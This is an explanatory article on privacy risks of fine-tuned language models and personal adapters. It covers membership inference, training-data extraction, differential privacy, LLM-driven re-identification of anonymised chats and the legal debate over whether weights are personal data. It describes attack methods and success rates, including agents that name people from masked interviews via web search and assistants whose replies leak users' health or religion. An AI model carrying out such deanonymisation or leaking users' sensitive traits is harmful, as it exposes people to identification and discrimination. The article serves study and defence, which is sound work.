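The study also tested some simple defenses. Stopping the training early didn't help much, because the test reached 95% of its final AUC within the first 5% of training on the news data. Limiting how much one training text could change the weights had no effect. Capping the number of texts per person did work. For artificial news users with a repeated phrase, the AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 texts each to almost 0.5 with five. But only a company with very many users would have enough data left after discarding that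 much. If Mara's company had used five messages from each of its 10,001 users, it would have had about 50,000 messages instead of about 30 million.

Mara probably couldn't run any of these tests herself on a commercial assistant. The tests require the probability the model gives to each token of a text she supplies, and Ran and colleagues noted in 2025 that public services such as OpenAI's developer platform did not provide the necessary information. She would also need the original model, which companies often don't release. The company can run the tests, and so can an auditor or regulator with access to both models.

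### Why the tests are weak on large pretraining sets

Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning and goes over most of it only once or a few times, so a single text affects the model much less. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason tests of single texts work poorly on large language models, and reports that newer tests combine evidence from many texts.

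Some earlier papers had reported good results on pretraining data, but their comparisons were faulty. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used test set that has Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. The two groups differ in much more than membership, since the newer articles cover newer events. A simple word-counting program that did not use the language model found 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, which was better than every real membership test on that set.

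An auditor could make the same mistake by using Mara's messages from after March 15 as non-members. Those messages can't have been in the training run for shared model 5, but she may have changed her tablets in April, and the test would then pick up the new drug's name rather than training membership. A company could avoid this by keeping a random few percent of every user's messages out of training, as a fair comparison for later tests.

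Wang and colleagues built a fair comparison from models whose developers had published the order of their training data. They took a copy of each model saved partway through training and compared texts used in training before that point with texts used after it. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differ only by chance. None of the six tests they tried did significantly better than guessing on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

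In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also covered the later stages of training, including fine-tuning on real users' chatbot conversations. They matched members and non-members for date, quality and vocabulary as far as they could, then ran 18 tests on models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these was among the simplest and only compares a text's loss with how much a compression program can shrink it. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion weights, then leveled off. Collections of math problems were much easier to detect than other material. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed the AUCs by as much as 0.42, which is more than the difference between guessing and the best average.

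Tests that use more computation do somewhat better. A tester can train many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and see which group the tested model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) did this for models with up to a billion weights and more than 20 billion tokens of training text. The tests could detect text from the training data, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

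Mara's shared model 5 falls between these cases. Detection is easier because the company fine-tuned the model, but harder because it used about 30 million messages from 10,001 people. Ilić and colleagues used sets of 10,000 texts in their main experiments and 250,000 at most. A single message from Mara is probably undetectable in shared model 5 unless she repeated it, but her personal adapter may well reveal which messages the company trained it on.

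### Recovering the text itself

A positive membership test shows only that the model responds to a text the tester already has. Extraction is more serious because it recovers text that the person doing it did not have. Usually, that person has the model generate many passages, then runs a membership test on them to pick out those that probably come from the training data. A better membership test therefore makes extraction more efficient. Ilić and colleagues expect theirs to do so, but they didn't try it.

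Fine-tuned models can repeat their training texts. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers planted made-up sentences in a set of restaurant and shop reviews, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on it. Without special protection, the model reproduced the planted sentences 80% of the time. Earlier work cited by Kandpal and colleagues found that models memorize more when they are larger and when their training data contains repeated text.

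There is much less evidence on personal adapters. The LoRA experiments described above measured membership, so they don't show how often someone with a copy of Mara's adapter could make it write out her sentences. But if the company trained the adapter to remember facts about her, that person could simply ask it what she takes for her migraines, without any extraction method. Until someone measures extraction on personal adapters, it is prudent to guard them as carefully as the chat logs.

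### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance what any such test can find. It is a property of the training method, which must include some randomness. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighboring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible results:

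Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) in S] + δ

In user-level differential privacy, two datasets are neighbors if they differ only in that one contains all of a certain user's data and the other contains none of it. A small ε means that training would be almost equally likely to produce the finished model with or without that user's data. The term δ, which is usually tiny, allows for an exception to this guarantee.

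This definition limits how well user inference can work. Let S be the set of models on which a test for Mara comes out positive. The test's true positive rate can then be at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, no test can detect more than about 2.7% of the users whose data trained the model. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so at the same false positive rate the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out, although real tests usually perform far below the limit.

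Many companies and researchers use a weaker version, example-level differential privacy, in which the two datasets differ by a single text, so the guarantee doesn't cover a person who wrote many. By the simplest calculation, a guarantee of ε = 1 per message becomes ε = 2,600 for Mara's 2,600 messages, which is effectively no guarantee. More exact calculations give lower figures, but the protection still weakens with every message she adds. When Kandpal and colleagues used example-level privacy on the Enron emails, the AUC of user inference fell from 0.88 to between 0.65 and 0.68. The share of users found at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 4.4% to about 9% or 10%, though with so few users in the data, that is a difference of a few people.

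To protect whole users, Chua and colleagues changed the training procedure. At each step, the software:

1. draws a random group of users;
2. computes the average gradient for several texts from each user;
3. shortens any user's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit;
4. averages the gradients over the group, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the weights.

The limit keeps one person's data from changing the weights much, and the noise hides the small change it does make. The model can still learn a pattern found in thousands of users' texts, because their gradients add up in the same direction and the noise is random.

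How much protecting users worsens a model's predictions depends heavily on the data. Chua and colleagues measured this effect using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 with LoRA on Enron emails from about 18,000 senders and on book summaries, where they protected each book as if it were a user.

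| | No protection | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 18.6 | 28.3 | 33.4 |
| Book summaries | 24.1 | 27.0 | 27.3 |

On the emails, even the loose privacy setting of ε = 8 raised perplexity by half. Emails probably resemble Mara's chats more than book summaries do, and the number of senders is of the same order of magnitude as her company's number of users.

In experiments, example-level privacy also reduced model quality by widely varying amounts. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Google's Gemma model this way cut its accuracy on three general benchmarks by 70%, 10% and 30%. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) reports that the loss depends on the fine-tuning method, and that changing all the weights gave the best overall balance of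 privacy and quality. Training also takes longer. Kandpal and colleagues needed 24 hours to train on the Enron emails with differential privacy and an hour and a half without it. Developers have also begun to pretrain whole models with differential privacy. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) mentions the first such model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards.

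User-level privacy suits shared weights. The company wants shared model 5 to learn what its customers have in common, such as how they phrase requests, and doesn't need it to learn that Mara quarreled with her brother. If she leaves, a model trained with a small ε is already close to one that never had her data. The company would have to choose this method before training, since it can't add the guarantee to a finished model.

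The same guarantee would defeat the purpose of Mara's personal adapter. She is the only user in the training data, so the neighboring dataset is empty, and the adapter would have to behave almost as if the company had trained it on nothing. Suppose she always wants German letters translated into English with British spelling, and an adapter trained without her data would have a 1% chance of doing so consistently. With ε = 1, training on her 3,000 messages could raise that chance to at most about 2.7%.

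Example-level privacy makes more sense for an adapter. The adapter could learn the British spelling in hundreds of her messages, while a remark she made only once would stay hidden. With just 3,000 messages, the noise might also obscure many of her habits. Example-level privacy would do little to hide her migraines, because she has written about them for two years.

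## Recognizing a person from behavior when names are removed

A company that removes Mara's name from her chats still has everything else in them, including her profession, her migraines, the quarrel with her brother and the way she writes. Re-identification means using such details to find out whose chats they are. The risk can last for years, since some companies keep de-identified chats that long. Mara's adapter doesn't contain her name either, but it comes entirely from her history.

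### How many facts it takes

Information theory measures in bits how far a fact narrows a search. One bit halves the number of candidates, so a fact that is true of a share p of people provides log₂(1/p) bits. Picking out one candidate among N takes log₂ N bits:

- one of 21 million accounts: log₂ 21,000,000 ≈ 24 bits
- one of 8 billion people: log₂ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 33 bits

Suppose someone has Mara's chats without her name and wants to find her among the 21 million accounts of a large service. With invented shares, six ordinary facts would narrow the search like this:

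| Fact | Share of all users | Bits on its own | Share of users who fit the rows above | Bits it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as a translator | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Lives in a certain city | 1 in 200 | 7.6 | 1 in 50 | 5.6 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 3 in 4 | 0.4 |
| Is in her early forties | 1 in 12 | 3.6 | 1 in 12 | 3.6 |
| Gets migraines | 1 in 7 | 2.8 | 1 in 5 | 2.3 |
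| Has a brother | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 26.0 | | 22.9 |

If these facts had nothing to do with each other, only one user in 67 million would fit all six, and Mara would probably be the only match. But in this example translators cluster in certain cities, and most of them are women. Once the searcher knows that the writer is a translator, the city and the gender are less surprising and therefore add less:

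bits from A and B = log₂(1/P(A)) + log₂(1/P(B, given A))

With this correction, one user in 8 million fits, so the searcher should expect two or three matching accounts besides Mara's. Learning that she translates from German could be enough to identify her. If a tenth of the remaining candidates do, the expected number of other matches falls to about 0.3. Learning that she can read a foreign language wouldn't narrow the search, because her job already implies it.

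Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite a well-known finding that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of people in the United States. They also cite a study of mobile phone records in which knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of people. A person's routine can therefore identify them too.

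### Inferring attributes from text

Before language models, a searcher usually needed personal facts about a writer in a table or had to read the text and note them down. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of whether language models could infer such facts from ordinary writing. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the study used 520 Reddit profiles that people had labeled with the writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and birthplace. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. The survey notes that people can make the same inferences, but more slowly.

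In a later study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated traits such as their age, gender or religion, then had a language model guess such traits from the remaining messages. The model correctly identified the country of 95% of the Indians and 81% of the Brazilians, whom it could recognize because they wrote in Portuguese. For a typical user, it guessed country and gender correctly from the first 5% of the history, and those guesses stayed correct as it read more.

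The errors followed stereotypes. The model correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only half of the women, often because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was male. It identified 53% of the Pakistanis correctly and mistook many of the rest for Americans or Britons. It didn't place any of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. Someone who relied on these guesses to identify a Pakistani woman who programs might rule her out at the first step and then accuse an American man.

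### Matching anonymous accounts to people

Lermen and colleagues used language models to identify people, not just guess their attributes. The models summarized each person's posts, compared the summary with many candidates, and either chose a match or chose none. The researchers measured precision, the share of chosen matches that were right, and recall, the share of all findable people who were matched correctly. The table gives recall at 99% precision for this system and for an older statistical method that doesn't use language models to find matches.

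| What they matched | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles with accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit users' posts in a general movie forum with their posts in specialist ones | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit users' comments with their own comments from at least a year later | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

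The movie experiment is the hardest of the three because the system had only people's opinions of films and nothing about their jobs or families. Even so, people who mentioned more films were easier to find. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

More candidates made the search harder, but only gradually. For the LinkedIn profiles, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to such results:

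recall in percent = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

For 21 million accounts, this gives about 33%. That is far outside the range they measured, and they warn that such extrapolations are coarse. Some of the people a searcher looks for will also have no account to find. When only one search in 10,000 had a true match, the system in the Reddit experiment with the year's gap could still find about 9% of the people who did have an account to find, at 90% precision.

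These recall figures are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous. To check their matches, the researchers needed Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and such people may not have been careful about what else they revealed. The Reddit experiments split one account in two, which makes the halves more alike than two separate accounts would be. The models may also have seen some of the posts during training. On the other hand, the researchers used models from 2025, and much stronger ones exist now.

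A searcher with no list of candidates can look for the person on the web. In another experiment by Lermen and colleagues, the researchers removed names, links and usernames from the profiles of 338 Hacker News users. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

### Results on chats with AI systems

Unlike forum posts, chats are short and written for a machine. The evidence on them is newer, and identification rates vary widely.

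Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they use AI at work, with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and judged that their agent had found nine of them. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for matches across all the interviews and could verify 43, or 3.4%. The scientists were easier to find because their papers are public. Similarly, a translator named in published books would be easier to find than one who translates only private letters.

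Nobody can confirm these matches without asking the people concerned, so Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five best setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models could do so in 15% to 28% from training alone, without web search, so taking down a web page may not help someone whose information was already in a model's training data. These people had all put details about themselves online, so the rates would be lower for the general population.

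*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave an agent masked conversations from real ChatGPT logs. The logs came from their own group, which had at most 12 members. The agent correctly named one member by combining a rough location, a role, a research topic, remarks about publications and the timing of a career move. One success isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that small clues in ordinary chats can combine as in the arithmetic above.

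The company that runs the assistant has an advantage over a stranger because it may hold earlier chats under the user's name to compare with the anonymous ones. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, simulated this with real conversations. They treated the most recent quarter of two collections as anonymous and tried to match it to the earlier conversations of known users, mainly by comparing embeddings.

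| | Coding assistants | General chats (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the collection | 146 | 25,357 |
| Conversations per user | 27 | 7 |
| Median words per conversation | 58 | 45 |
| Known users to find | about 30 | about 500 to 1,500 |
| Known users linked to at least one conversation | about 50% to 75% | up to about 10% |

At these settings, the method also wrongly matched up to 10% of the users who weren't in the earlier data. Random guessing would have found at most 5% of the coding users and 1% of the others. The coding users were easier to find because there were fewer of them and each had written more. Mara has written far more than users in either group, but her company has many more users than the coding collection, so neither group's result applies directly to her.

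If her company has stored her chats without an account number and she asks it to delete them, it might use the same method to find some of them. At this error rate, it would also delete some chats that belong to other people.

### What an assistant's replies reveal about its user

A personalized assistant can also reveal facts about its user to other people without stating them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel for someone with diabetes and requests a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. A colleague who reads the request can guess that the person has diabetes.

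Researchers gave five models memory records about invented users. A few of each user's records pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as pregnancy, religion or financial trouble. The models then answered routine messages about travel, meals or meetings, none of which required the sensitive records. Another language model read only the message and the reply and made three guesses at the attribute. The researchers sampled five replies for each case and measured how much more often the guesser was right when the memory contained the sensitive records than when it didn't.

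When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute outright in less than 1% of cases, but the guesser could still infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3%, respectively. The other two models did worse, at 27.4% and 37.4%.

If Mara's assistant asked a conference hotel for a dark, quiet room and no strong scents, the organizer might infer that she has migraines. The organizer already knows who she is, so this is attribute inference, not re-identification. But if the company removed her name from a copy of her assistant, the copy's replies could still contain the same cues. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether such cues, taken together, can identify a person.

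### The adapter as a record of a person

An image adapter trained on photographs of one person makes an image model draw that person. Anyone with the file and the matching model can run it and see the face, so removing the name from the file does little to hide who the person is.

A model's weights also contain information about the person it was trained on. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), researchers fine-tuned more than 60,000 image models, each on one person, and treated each model's weights as a point in a space. They could change the person a model drew by moving its point, and could pick new points that produced models of realistic people. This means that different people's models encode appearance in a similar way. However, being able to draw a person's likeness does not mean being able to recover the photographs used in training.

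Software can read some facts from an image adapter without running it:

- In *Learning on LoRAs* (2024), researchers trained networks to predict attributes of a celebrity from an adapter made with that celebrity's pictures. They also predicted which kinds of object were in another adapter's training images.
- *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates the number of training images, with an average error of 0.36 images.
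- *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes using this kind of reading for safety, to screen uploaded adapters for child abuse material. Its researchers trained harmless adapters on known subjects, including faces grouped by apparent age, to see whether the weights reveal the subject. They argue that rescaling an adapter or saving it at a different precision shouldn't hide the subject if the adapter is still to work.

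Reading an adapter is harder than reading an ordinary table of numbers, because many different files do exactly the same thing. The correction is the product BA, and doubling every number in B while halving every number in A leaves it unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix G with r rows and r columns:

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts each adapter to a standard form that is the same for all equivalent files. Its software could then classify adapters for both image and language models by their attributes and predict how well they perform.

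Researchers have shown less about identifying the person behind an adapter trained on text. The membership tests by Ran and colleagues work only for someone who already has the texts. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require them. It uses a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning to search a large public collection for documents similar to the training data. A news classifier trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly selected documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. Applied to Mara's adapter, a method like this might select public texts about translation and migraines, which would reveal her topics but not her sentences or her name.

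None of these text experiments identified a person from a personal adapter. Someone probably could in some cases, because a working adapter has to reproduce the preferences and habits that distinguish its owner. Whoever holds Mara's adapter could generate as much text as they like and compare it with work she has signed. But Pham and colleagues matched people's own words, and an adapter's imitation might identify its owner less reliably or, if it exaggerates her habits, more reliably. Until someone has measured this, the company has no good basis for calling a nameless adapter anonymous, and the law has its own test for anonymity.

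### How much rewriting helps

Most companies and researchers who share chats use software to mask names, places, organizations and similar items. This often leaves other identifying details in place. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that participants agreed to have their chats published, but that removing everything identifying was very hard. One participant had mentioned becoming an assistant professor in 2018 and taking a leadership job at a company in early 2023, which might be enough for someone to find them on LinkedIn.

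Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared several defenses on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had already matched to a person or a small group. They had three models try to re-identify the interviewees from each rewritten version, and measured how many useful combinations of facts, such as a person's job and their view of AI, a reader could still recover.

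| Defense | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar items | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier method with repeated rewriting | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, their own method | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
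| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA does better than the earlier method because it looks for what makes each interview traceable instead of using a fixed list of attributes. A model with web search finds the revealing passages, and other models then replace only those. In Mara's case, "I translate patents for dental implants" might become "I translate technical documents". The method isn't guaranteed to work against stronger attackers.

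Wen and Li found a similar pattern in 143 of their artificial interviews, chosen because at least one model could identify the subject. On average, the models identified the subject in 75.1% of the original interviews and 62.0% of the masked ones. Paraphrasing the masked text reduced this to 45.9%, and replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34.2%. Some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. False details can also lead a searcher to an innocent stranger.

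Instructing the attacking model to respect privacy brought the average down to 21.6%, but only the attacker can give that instruction. In 37% of the cases where a model then withheld the name, it had already found the name through web searches.

Pham and colleagues got much worse results from rewriting. They tried a tool that standardizes writing style and another that masks identifiers and removes quirks such as emoji and catchphrases, but neither greatly reduced the number of users they could link. Their attacker had the user's earlier chats for comparison and needed to link only one conversation. Suppose Mara's 3,000 messages form 300 conversations, and rewriting leaves each with a 0.5% chance of being linked to her. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one is linked is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%.

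## Deciding whether the weights are personal data

If a model's weights are personal data, Mara's rights over her chats extend to the model. She could ask for a copy of her adapter, object to its use or demand its erasure. The company would need a legal ground even to store the file, and if someone stole it, the theft would be a data breach. If the weights are not personal data, she can still complain about what the assistant tells people about her, but the GDPR doesn't stop the company from keeping the model.

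The GDPR covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person and excludes anonymous information, but it doesn't mention model weights. Regulators and lawyers therefore argue about whether a model's weights relate to a particular person and how easily someone could identify that person from them.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. In 2024, the Irish authority asked the board whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The board answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) and told authorities to decide case by case.

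Under the board's test, a model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data helped train it: that someone extracts personal data about that person from the weights, and that the model gives out such data in reply to a question, whether or not the questioner was looking for it. The board calls the permitted likelihood "insignificant" but gives no figure.

Authorities have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. That includes the cost and time of an attempt, the available technology, and what else the searcher could find out. A model that only employees can reach may need less testing than one anyone can download. But authorities also consider people who get hold of the model without permission, and they look at the weights directly, because a filter that blocks answers about Mara doesn't stop someone who has copied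 the files.

This test is hard to satisfy for every person. Suppose the company tests shared model 5 for leaks about 200 of its 10,001 users, picked at random. If the model has memorized an odd remark that one user repeated forty times, the chance that the sample includes that user is only 2%. The company would do better to pick the people most at risk, such as those who wrote the most or repeated themselves. It should also test for leaks about people who never used the assistant, such as Mara's brother, who is in the training data because she wrote about him.

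### Models designed to reproduce one person

The EDPB says a model cannot be anonymous if it is designed to provide personal data about the people whose data it was trained on, because it necessarily contains information about them. The board's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it, and a model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training.

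Some personal adapters fit these examples closely. If Mara's company trained adapter 4417 to draft letters in her style, the case matches the board's voice example, with writing in place of a voice. If it trained the adapter to state which tablets she takes, the second example applies.

An adapter that has learned only to use British spelling is a less obvious case, since nobody designed it to give out facts about Mara, but a simpler argument applies to it. In a 2017 judgment on a candidate's exam answers, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The company made adapter 4417 to fit answers to Mara, and its adapter register records that the file is hers. As long as the register exists, the file is very probably personal data, even if it holds only a spelling preference. The same argument applies to the eight numbers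 per user in LINEUP.

Deleting the register would break that link without necessarily making the adapter anonymous, since its imitation of her writing might still identify her.

Shared model 5 is different. The company designed it to serve all its customers, so it has to pass or fail the general test.

### The evidence a company has to show

A company that calls its model anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB lists what authorities may look at, and Mara's company could prepare the following for shared model 5.

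| What authorities examine | What would help the company |
|---|---|
| Choice and preparation of the training data | Records showing which personal details it removed before training, and why it left others in |
| Training method | Few passes over the data; differential privacy for whole users |
| Limits on the model's answers | Filters, which help only against people who question the model, not against those who have the weights |
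| Audits | A review confirming that engineers built the model as planned |
| Tests | Membership, extraction and similar tests on the most exposed people, with dates, methods and results |
| Other documents | A risk assessment, the data protection officer's advice, and the information given to companies that use the model |

No single factor determines whether the weights are personal data. Passing a test shows only that the model resists that kind of attack, so a company that tested shared model 5 in 2024 would have to consider the stronger membership tests of 2026.

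The board also suggests recording the ratio of training data to weights. Mara's 3,000 messages contain about 120,000 words, and her adapter has about 4.2 million weights, or 35 per word. If shared model 5 has 7 billion weights, it has about six per word of its 1.2-billion-word fine-tuning data, and those weights also store what it learned in pretraining. The adapter therefore has much more capacity per word to memorize its training data. The board sets no limit for this ratio.

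If the documents don't convince the authority, it may conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The company should therefore run the tests before it erases a departing user's data, because checking whether a suspicious sentence came from the training data requires comparing the two. It should keep the results, which don't need to contain anyone's messages.

### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

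Five months before the opinion, one German regulator had reached the opposite conclusion. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that language models store no personal data.

The authority's argument starts with tokens. The name "Mia Müller" reaches the model as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which contains information about a woman called Mia. Training only adjusts how these fragments relate to each other. If "ller" often follows "Mü", that reflects German usage in general. The authority contrasts these fragments and their relationships with what the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers, which each point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one.

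The authority knows that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce their training data, but it doubts that this proves the data is stored in the legal sense. A plausible sentence about someone may match the training data by coincidence. Deliberately extracting training data takes expertise, money and access to the original data, and may be illegal in Germany. Under the Court's case law, methods that are illegal or take disproportionate effort don't count as means of identification.

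On this view, Mara could ask the company to correct or erase what its chatbot says about her, but she would have no rights over the model. Keeping her adapter on a server after she left would not count as processing her data, though using it to write about her would.

The token argument would also imply that her diary, saved as an ordinary text file, isn't personal data, because the file stores it as codes for single letters and no single letter is about her. The order of the letters matters, and so does whether someone can recover that order. The authority anticipates part of this objection by pointing out that a key can restore all of an encrypted text, while no key restores a model's whole training set. But information can be about a person even if most of the original is gone. For example, a heavily compressed photograph can still show whose face it is, even though the lost detail can't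 be recovered.

The model could name Mara's tablets by coincidence, because about one person in seven gets migraines and a guess will sometimes be right. The company can check this by asking the model from before fine-tuning the same question. If the original model names the tablets in 3 answers out of 100 and the model with Mara's adapter names them in 60, coincidence is a poor explanation.

The argument about effort is more convincing, but mainly for outsiders attacking a large public model. Mara's company doesn't have to attack anything, because it has her messages, her adapter and the original model, and may lawfully use them all together. The argument is stronger for shared model 5, where a single message of hers is probably undetectable and a stranger would have to work hard for an uncertain result.

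The two authorities also disagree about membership tests. Hamburg holds that a positive result shows only that a text was probably used in training, not whether the model stores it. The EDPB treats the possibility of such tests as a reason to doubt that a model is anonymous. Hamburg's point is weakest for a model trained only on the chats of patients with a rare disease, because knowing that someone's chats were used in training is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

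Not all German authorities share Hamburg's view. The federal commissioner stated in a press release (BfDI, 2025) that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

### The earlier case for treating some models as personal data

Six years before either authority published its view, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued in *Algorithms that remember* that information about the training data can be recovered from a trained model. They cited membership inference and also model inversion, in which someone uses a model's outputs to infer characteristics of the people it was trained on. As a thought experiment, they proposed that the law might classify a model as personal data if such an attack works on it, and asked which rights would follow and how useful those rights would be.

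Their argument covers only some models, depending on what an attacker can learn from them. Mara's adapter is a strong candidate for personal data because researchers have detected the training texts of similar adapters. Shared model 5 would be personal data for a user whose data an attacker could recover, but perhaps not for Mara. This is awkward because the weights would be personal data on account of a few people, and the company would then have to work out what the others may demand. If someone asked for erasure and the model revealed nothing about them, the company would have little to erase.

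A reply, *Governing machine learning models*, disputes the argument and objects more broadly to the courts' habit of widening "personal data" until it includes everything to do with data. That worry is reasonable for shared models but has less force for a file that a company made from one person's messages for that person's use.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes a position in between. It treats the prompt as what identifies the person, so the answer depends, for each application, on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt. A stranger has no reason to ask shared model 5 about a translator named Mara and her quarrel, but her brother does, and he knows enough to phrase the question well. On this approach, the same weights could hold personal data in an assistant open to the public but not in a program that only sorts invoices.

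### Two copyright rulings on what weights contain

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, where it matters whether a model contains a copy of a work. In November 2025, two courts gave different answers within a week of each other.

The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI after simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs largely word for word. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the whole training set. The Munich Regional Court held on November 11 that the lyrics were present in the models, even if only as probabilities, and that memorizing them was a reproduction under copyright law.

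In London, the picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The High Court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On November 4 it held that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a model, but that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it doesn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures.

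The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of the infringing copy.

The two courts disagree less than it seems, because they had different evidence. The Munich judges could read the lyrics in the model's answers, while the London case proceeded on the basis that the weights held no copies. Both outcomes are compatible with judging each model separately. But the Munich reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's, because song lyrics also reach a model as tokens.

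Neither ruling decides whether weights are personal data. Copyright protects the wording of a song or the composition of a picture, but not the fact that Mara gets migraines. A model could reveal that fact without reproducing any of her sentences, so it might contain personal data about her even if it contains no copy of her messages.

### EDPS v SRB and the recipient's point of view

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice made it clearer that data can be personal for one organization and not for another. The case, summarized in the Court's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes that only it could link back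 to them, and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors about this recipient.

Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) sets out three results. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Coded data is not always personal data from the recipient's point of view. The duty to inform people applies when the organization collects the data, regardless of what a later recipient can find out. The SRB falls under separate rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that those rules define personal data as the GDPR does, so the reasoning also matters to companies.

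Suppose Mara's company sends two contractors a copy of adapter 4417 without the register. The first stores an encrypted backup without the key and has no realistic way to identify Mara, so the file is probably not personal data for that contractor. The second tests adapters for quality and can run this one. If the adapter generates text about migraines, a brother and patents for dental implants, the contractor might find her with a web search despite the code number. For Mara's company, which has the register, the file remains personal data in both cases, and the company should have told her about such recipients when it collected her messages.

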